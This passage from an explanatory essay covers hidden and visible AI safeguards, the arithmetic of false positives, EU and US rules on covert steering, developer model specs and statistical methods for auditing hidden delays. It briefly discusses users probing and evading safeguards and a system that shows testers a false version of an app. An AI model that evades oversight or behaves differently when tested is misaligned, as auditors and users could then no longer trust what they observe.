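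The notice is still in place as of December 2026. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that users see a message when the model switches and a label on the answer. It lists frontier AI development among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September. In those categories, Anthropic charges for some requests even when it blocks them before the model answers, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. Charging makes it more expensive to probe the safeguards' limits without hiding anything from users, although an innocent user who is flagged by mistake also pays. None of this shows how many determined users have learned to evade the visible safeguard, so it is still unclear how much openness weakens it.

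### Who gets caught by mistake?

Even an accurate safeguard can catch mostly innocent people when its targets are rare. In a hypothetical example, an AI service receives one request from each of 1,000,000 people, 100 of whom the safeguard is meant to stop. It catches 90 of them, but it also wrongly flags 0.02% of the other 999,900, or about 200 people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
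| True targets | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 200 | 999,700 | 999,900 |
| Total | 290 | 999,710 | 1,000,000 |

The safeguard wrongly flags only one innocent person in 5,000, but 200 of the 290 people it flags, about 69%, are innocent. The 290 flagged requests make up 0.029% of traffic, close to Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% for Fable 5. Anthropic's figure doesn't measure how many of the affected users were real targets, so the true share of mistakes could have been much lower or higher than 69%, and a small share of traffic is no evidence that a safeguard is accurate.

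If the safeguard is hidden, none of the 200 can appeal, because they don't know that anything has happened. The operator also loses the complaints that would reveal its mistakes. The safeguard left 999,700 innocent people alone, but they can't be sure that it did, which is the suspicion Mowshowitz describes.

A visible safeguard might have to be much cruder. Suppose it wrongly flags about 2,000 people, ten times as many as the hidden one, but each sees a notice and loses five minutes switching to another model. Together they lose about 167 hours. If each of the 200 people wrongly flagged by the hidden safeguard loses two hours to a bad answer, they lose 400 hours in total. On these assumptions, innocent users would lose less time with the visible safeguard unless it wrongly flags at least 24 times as many of them as the hidden one.

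That calculation leaves out the people the safeguard is meant to stop. If notices help 20 more of the 100 targets get through, the operator has to weigh the 233 hours saved against whatever those 20 go on to do. For a spam filter, the saved hours clearly matter more. If the safeguard blocks help with a biological weapon, 20 more successes would far outweigh the saved hours, and the case for secrecy would be much stronger, provided the notices do make that difference.

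Mistakes also tend to fall repeatedly on the same people. In the example, each person sends one request, but a university group that studies how to train AI models may send hundreds that all look suspicious for the same reason. The group could spend a year with a worse tool than its rivals have and conclude that its ideas were bad.

### Can anything replace a notice?

An operator with a good reason not to tell people each time it steers them could protect them in other ways. It could let independent auditors inspect the safeguard, tell people later, or give them somewhere to complain.

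Auditors would be good at finding mistaken flags. In the invented example, an auditor who read a random 100 of the 290 flagged requests would very likely find between 60 and 78 innocent ones, enough to show that the safeguard mostly affected the wrong people. Missed targets are much harder to find, because there are only ten among the 999,710 unflagged requests. An auditor could also check whether the operator applies the rule for its stated purpose or mainly against competitors. Fable 5's critics trusted Anthropic least on this point.

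All this requires access to the flagged requests. A research centre at the Norwegian institute Simula reviewed the Fable 5 system card and identified the covert safeguard as a concern in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The researchers set out to assess the documentation, not the models, so they could establish that Anthropic had announced a hidden safeguard but not whom it had affected. They also found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the card's best benchmark results.

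Organisations often give a smaller group a fuller account than they give the public. Anthropic publishes its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals, with some passages removed, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its protections. All its full-time employees, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company can read the complete version. An auditor of a hidden safeguard would need similar access without working for the operator, and would have to keep users' requests confidential.

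Visible safeguards need less of this machinery, because anyone can test them. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous paper, gave Fable 5 harmless multiple-choice questions and counted how many it refused. Such tests go out of date whenever the company adjusts the safeguard, but anyone can repeat them without permission.

An audit does little for the individual. Learning that 69% of flags were mistakes doesn't help a researcher who lost a month to bad answers. Delayed disclosure can help, and it suits cases where the need for secrecy ends, as when a bank finishes an investigation and explains why it held a payment. An AI company could similarly tell customers each month that it had limited some of their answers, without saying exactly which. An evader would learn less from this than from an immediate notice, and an innocent researcher would know to check that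 month's work.

The delay before disclosure has to have a fixed limit, because an operator facing a permanent threat can always say it is too early to disclose. Late disclosure may also leave most of the effect in place, as in Loewenstein's experiment on defaults. A researcher who has already published a benchmark or chosen a design would find it even harder to start again.

If the safeguard is to stay hidden, a complaints office can't tell unaffected people that nothing happened and refuse to comment to everyone else, because an evader could infer from a refusal that the safeguard had affected them. The office would have to give everyone the same answer while someone independent checked the records and quietly corrected any mistakes. Complainants would have to trust a process whose result they never learned, and people who suspected nothing would never use it.

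People with a legitimate reason could instead prove it in advance. Anthropic lets people who do defensive cybersecurity work apply for verification if the safeguards on its Opus models get in their way. Verification protects honest specialists without showing evaders where the limits are. But the rule must be public, because applicants have to know that a restriction exists. Verification also favours established organisations, which can document their work more easily than a student working alone.

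## What do present rules forbid, and could a breach be detected?

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general rule against steering people covertly. The closest is the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024 and bans some manipulative AI. Other laws cover particular services, such as social media and internet access, and AI developers have written rules for their own models. The lift's owner could probably slow the doors without breaking any of these rules, but an internet provider that secretly slowed its customers' connections to change their habits would break EU law.

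### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the Act prohibits certain manipulative AI systems. The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. The European Commission adopted non-binding guidelines on it two days later. Companies that breach the prohibition risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. A prohibited practice remains unlawful even if people consent to it, according to *Chapter II*, an independent guide to the Act.

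The ban applies only to a system that meets all the conditions, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices*. The Act also covers only AI systems. A learning controller would normally qualify, but a simple timer that held the doors for the same five seconds would not.

The ban's first condition is that the system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The lift delay isn't subliminal, because passengers notice the wait. A sign falsely saying that the lift is faulty would be deceptive, but it is doubtful whether silence is. Using badge data to find the least patient passengers would make the delay look more manipulative, although personalisation is not enough by itself. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, tailoring adverts to people's preferences is not inherently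 manipulative.

The technique must also have the aim or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. The word "effect" matters when a controller has learned the delay by itself. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban applies even when nobody intends to manipulate. An owner could still argue that a learned technique is not "purposefully" manipulative, but that argument weakens once someone has seen the logs and kept the setting.

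The distortion must come from appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they choose something they otherwise wouldn't have. Some passengers take the stairs because of the delay, but they know how long the lift takes, which is most of what they need for that choice. They don't know that the owner could shorten the wait, but that matters more when they decide whether to complain.

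Finally, the decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The lift almost certainly fails this condition. Someone who makes four journeys a day and waits five extra seconds each time loses about 77 minutes over 230 working days, which a regulator would struggle to call significant. The European Commission counts physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and considers how harm accumulates, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Someone who finds standing painful therefore has a stronger case than the average passenger. It is less certain whether a regulator could add up a few seconds from each of a million people in thousands of buildings and call the total significant.

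Misleading route advice meets more of the conditions. Suppose the planner on the commuters' two roads publishes the honest rule but secretly runs the ideal plan. Drivers receive false information about how the advice works. Those sent to the steady road would not take it if they knew the truth, because the other road would save them nearly seven minutes on average. Yet the average trip is about 50 seconds shorter than under the honest rule, so it would be hard to show significant harm. If a planner instead secretly sent drivers over an icy mountain road to keep the motorway clear, an accident would be reasonably likely, and the deception would probably meet every condition.

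The harm threshold keeps the ban from covering every pushy advert or irritating menu. But it also lets an operator stay within the law by harming each person only slightly, as a controller does when it learns to keep delays too short for anyone to complain.

### Rules that reach friction directly

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and other services that store users' content, comes closest to requiring services to notify the user in each case. Under Article 17, a service that restricts a post or an account because of illegal content or a breach of its terms must give the user a statement of reasons. This includes demotion, where the post stays up but fewer people see it. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, whether software was involved and how to appeal.

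In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that the social network X had breached this duty when it restricted the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch doctoral researcher, without properly telling him why. Other people had noticed that his account no longer came up in searches.

Article 17 exempts deceptive commercial content sent in bulk, so platforms don't have to warn spammers. European lawmakers therefore accepted the main argument for hidden limits, but applied it only to spammers. The duty doesn't cover ordinary ranking either. A platform that shows a post to few people because it predicts few clicks doesn't have to give the writer an individual explanation, although Article 27 requires it to publish the main parameters of its recommendation system.

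Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their free and informed decisions. The design doesn't have to cause significant harm to be banned. But the ban applies only to online platforms, and it leaves out practices that EU consumer and data protection law already covers.

Internet providers face the strictest rules on slowing people down. The EU's 2015 open-internet regulation requires them to treat all traffic equally, apart from reasonable traffic management, which must be transparent, proportionate and not based on commercial considerations. They may go further only for limited reasons, such as security or exceptional congestion, and only for as long as necessary. A provider that slowed video in the evening to sell a more expensive package would break the regulation even if it announced the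 policy. Contracts must disclose the policy by explaining how traffic management could affect the service, but nobody has to tell a customer that a particular film is buffering because the provider deliberately slowed it.

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. An omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has accepted since 1980 that a small harm to many people can be substantial. The unfairness test therefore fits hidden friction better than the AI Act does, particularly in services people can't easily leave.

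The FTC used this law in 2014 to sue the phone company AT&T, which had sold "unlimited" data plans and then sharply slowed the data of customers who used more than a certain amount. AT&T agreed in 2019 to pay $60 million and to disclose such limits prominently. The case depended on what the company had promised. A landlord who has never said anything about the speed of the lifts would be harder to accuse of deception, and could answer a charge of unfairness by pointing to the electricity the delay saves.

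Even the technical rules for lifts don't help the tenants much. American accessibility standards require the doors to stay fully open for at least three seconds after someone inside selects a floor, but they set no maximum.

EU consumer law also forbids misleading omissions. In 2020 the French consumer authority fined Apple €25 million for not telling iPhone owners that software updates could slow phones with old batteries. Apple said the purpose was to stop the phones from shutting down unexpectedly, but this defensible aim did not excuse its failure to tell owners.

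On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act to replace the directive behind this part of consumer law. The Act is not yet law. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would extend a ban like the one on deceptive platform interfaces to every trader with an online interface. The ban would cover designs "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", and the Commission could add specific designs to a blacklist without new legislation. It could also fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some large cross-border infringements. The rules would apply 12 months after the Act enters into force.

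The new ban could cover misleading advice from a navigation app, which has an online interface, but not the operation of lift doors, which don't have one. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome many of the proposal's ideas but question its scope and coherence. They also leave open whether it would protect people well in dealings with AI agents.

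| Rule | Policy disclosure | Case notice |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | No, it bans the practice | No |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 (restricted posts and accounts) | No, though Article 14 requires it | Yes, except for bulk commercial deception |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 (deceptive interfaces) | No | No |
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 (recommendation systems) | Yes | No |
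| EU open-internet regulation | Yes | No |
| EU law on misleading omissions | Yes, where the fact matters to a consumer's decision | Not usually |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act, Section 5 | Only where silence would mislead | Not usually |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 (proposed) | No | No |

### The rules developers write for their models

An AI model that many people depend on is also subject to its developer's rules. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026, describing how it wants the model to behave and why. The constitution states that Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason, and should not pursue hidden agendas. It adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

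Like Thaler and Sunstein's publicity principle, the test requires willingness to disclose, not actual disclosure. It has the same weakness, because a model that judged its influence acceptable would pass. Other passages are more concrete. Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. It should not give a watered-down answer while pretending to have done its best.

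These rules apply to the model. Anthropic's own promises in the constitution are mostly to Claude, about how the company will treat it, not to users. This gap became important when Anthropic secretly made some of Claude Fable 5's answers worse. Claude would have broken its constitution by doing the same on its own initiative.

OpenAI's equivalent, the *Model Spec* (October 2025), says the model must never steer users towards an agenda of its own, whether by manipulation, selective emphasis or concealing relevant facts. It also bars the model from pursuing revenue for OpenAI. In one example, a user who is short of money and has simple needs is considering a paid plan, and the model should explain that the free one may be enough.

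OpenAI has revised the document since then, most recently on 29 October 2026. The latest edition is built around five values, including honesty and transparency, and support for human agency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with an earlier edition and found the two similar in practice. According to a passage he quotes, a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines that person's agency. So a model shouldn't secretly steer someone to the stairs because it predicts they will be grateful later. It should raise the point and let the person decide. This limits hidden paternalism, but it isn't a publicity test, because it doesn't depend on whether the model could defend its influence openly.

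Unlike the constitution, the Model Spec includes commitments to the public about OpenAI's own conduct. In its "red-line principles", which Mowshowitz reports are unchanged, OpenAI promises not to allow its models to be used for manipulation at scale or for undermining human autonomy. It also promises users of ChatGPT and its other consumer products transparency about the important rules behind the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that, in those products, the company will never use system messages, the background instructions that users don't see, to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity.

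OpenAI encourages outside developers who build on its models to follow the transparency principles but doesn't require them to, and it accepts that users may not know when a developer has changed the model's usual neutral stance. A power company's chatbot could therefore favour one tariff without the customer knowing, unless this broke OpenAI's separate usage policies or consumer law. The Model Spec also covers only the model, not the rest of the product. If a company slowed the service for some users before their requests reached the model, the model would still comply with the Model Spec.

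Both companies can revise their documents at any time, and neither document gives users a way to enforce it. A published promise can still have legal force in the United States, where the FTC has long held that a company deceives consumers when it breaks public promises, such as those in its privacy policy. A company that promises more therefore takes on more legal risk, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep the wording vague.

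### What the logs need to contain

These rules are hard to enforce if nobody can detect the steering. The best evidence is a log that the operator keeps automatically. For each lift journey, it would record the floor, the time, how long the doors stayed open and how long safety required them to stay open. An auditor could find the added delay by subtracting the required time from the actual time, without any statistics.

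Recording the reason for an action is harder. A person who sets a timer can write "to save energy" beside it, but a learning controller has only its estimate that a seven-second hold brings a better reward than a four-second one. The operator can instead run a second copy of the controller that receives no reward for reducing demand and only records what it would have done. A consistent difference between the two suggests steering. The log should also include every change to the reward, with the date and the name of the person who approved it.

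The operator could delete or alter embarrassing log entries. Sending a copy of the log to an outside body each day would make that much harder. The AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, a category that includes AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying electricity. A controller that only adjusts lift doors to save energy would probably not count as high-risk.

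### Finding a two-second delay

Without complete logs, the operator can switch off the energy policy for a random selection of journeys, and an auditor can compare their average wait with that of the steered journeys. Because the selection is random, a busy morning or an old motor should affect both groups equally.

The number of journeys depends on the size of the delay, δ, and on how much waits vary anyway, which their standard deviation, σ, measures. Suppose the auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no delay, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of observations needed in each group is then approximately

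n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For a two-second delay and waits with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, n = 2 × 7.84 × 100 ÷ 4 = 392.

An employee who makes four lift journeys a day would need 196 working days to collect both groups of journeys, and the controller's settings might have changed many times by then. The employee also cannot switch the policy off, so there would be no second group. In a building with 900 journeys a day, an auditor could collect enough data in a day.

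The delay's size has a large effect on the work involved.

| Added delay | Journeys needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 63 |
| 2 seconds | 392 |
| 1 second | 1,568 |
| 2 seconds, but only for one passenger in ten | about 39,200 |

These figures assume that journeys are independent, but waits within the same hour tend to be similar. If the auditor samples 20 journeys an hour and their waits have a correlation of 0.05, the two-second test needs nearly twice as many journeys, about 764 in each group. The auditor can save effort by measuring how long the doors stay open instead of the whole wait. If that time varies by just three seconds, about 36 journeys in each group would be enough.

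### Testing from outside

Outsiders can't usually switch a policy off, but they can run paired tests, in which two testers make the same request at the same time and differ in one respect. They might ask a navigation service for the same route from the same street corner, one using an account that always follows the advice and the other using one that often ignores it. Traffic affects both, so most of the ordinary variation cancels out. If the paired results have a correlation of 0.8, the two-second delay takes about 79 pairs to detect, or 158 observations instead of 784.

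A paired test finds unequal treatment, so it would miss a delay that the operator imposed on everyone. To detect such a delay, outsiders need another baseline, such as the manufacturer's normal door time or the same product's performance before an update. John Poole, whose company Primate Labs makes a program that tests phone speed, found Apple's slowdown this way in December 2017. He compared scores uploaded by many iPhone owners. Under an earlier version of Apple's software, most phones of one model scored about the same, but under later versions groups of much slower phones appeared. A single owner could have attributed the slowdown to the phone's age. Apple confirmed the practice two days after Poole published the results.

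Poole's comparison showed that software was slowing the phones, but not why; Apple had to explain that. Similarly, evidence of a two-second delay in a lift doesn't rule out a cautious safety setting. Steering becomes a more likely explanation if the delay is longest on the floors where people are most likely to give up waiting, since safety would not explain that pattern. Records of what the controller was rewarded for could settle the question.

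### When everyone gets different treatment

Personalised steering is much harder to detect from averages. If the controller delays only one passenger in ten by two seconds, the average delay is 0.2 seconds, and detecting it takes 100 times as many journeys as detecting an average delay of two seconds. An auditor who knew which passengers to look at would still need only 392 of their journeys in each group.

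The auditor can search for the affected passengers by testing separate groups, such as people on each floor or at each time of day, but running many tests creates false alarms. With 20 groups and a 5% risk in each, one group on average will seem to have a delay when none of them does. A stricter threshold for each test solves this, but each side of every comparison then needs about 745 journeys instead of 392. Even then, the auditor has to guess the right groups, and a controller that adapts to individuals may not follow any grouping an auditor would think of.

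Testers may also receive better treatment than real users. In 2017 the *New York Times* revealed that Uber had used a tool called Greyball to identify officials investigating its service and show them a false version of the app, with cars that didn't exist. A learning system could produce a similar result without anyone planning it. If a tester always waits for the lift, for example, holding the doors never makes that person walk, so the controller may learn not to do it.

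Auditors can reduce this problem by recruiting ordinary users who agree to share their records, or by getting the operator's logs for each individual. The logs are more complete, but they show the auditor who went where and when, so they need privacy protections. The operator could also permanently exclude a random group of users from steering. An auditor could then compare the other users with that group, looking for a few very long waits as well as a change in the average.

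All of the stronger methods require access that outsiders don't automatically have. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to provide some of it. They must pay for an independent audit every year and give data to approved researchers who study certain risks to society. The Commission designated Google Maps as one of these platforms in 2023. Tenants who suspect that their building's lift is covertly steering them have no comparable right. Unless the lease grants access, an auditor needs the owner's permission to see the lift's logs.
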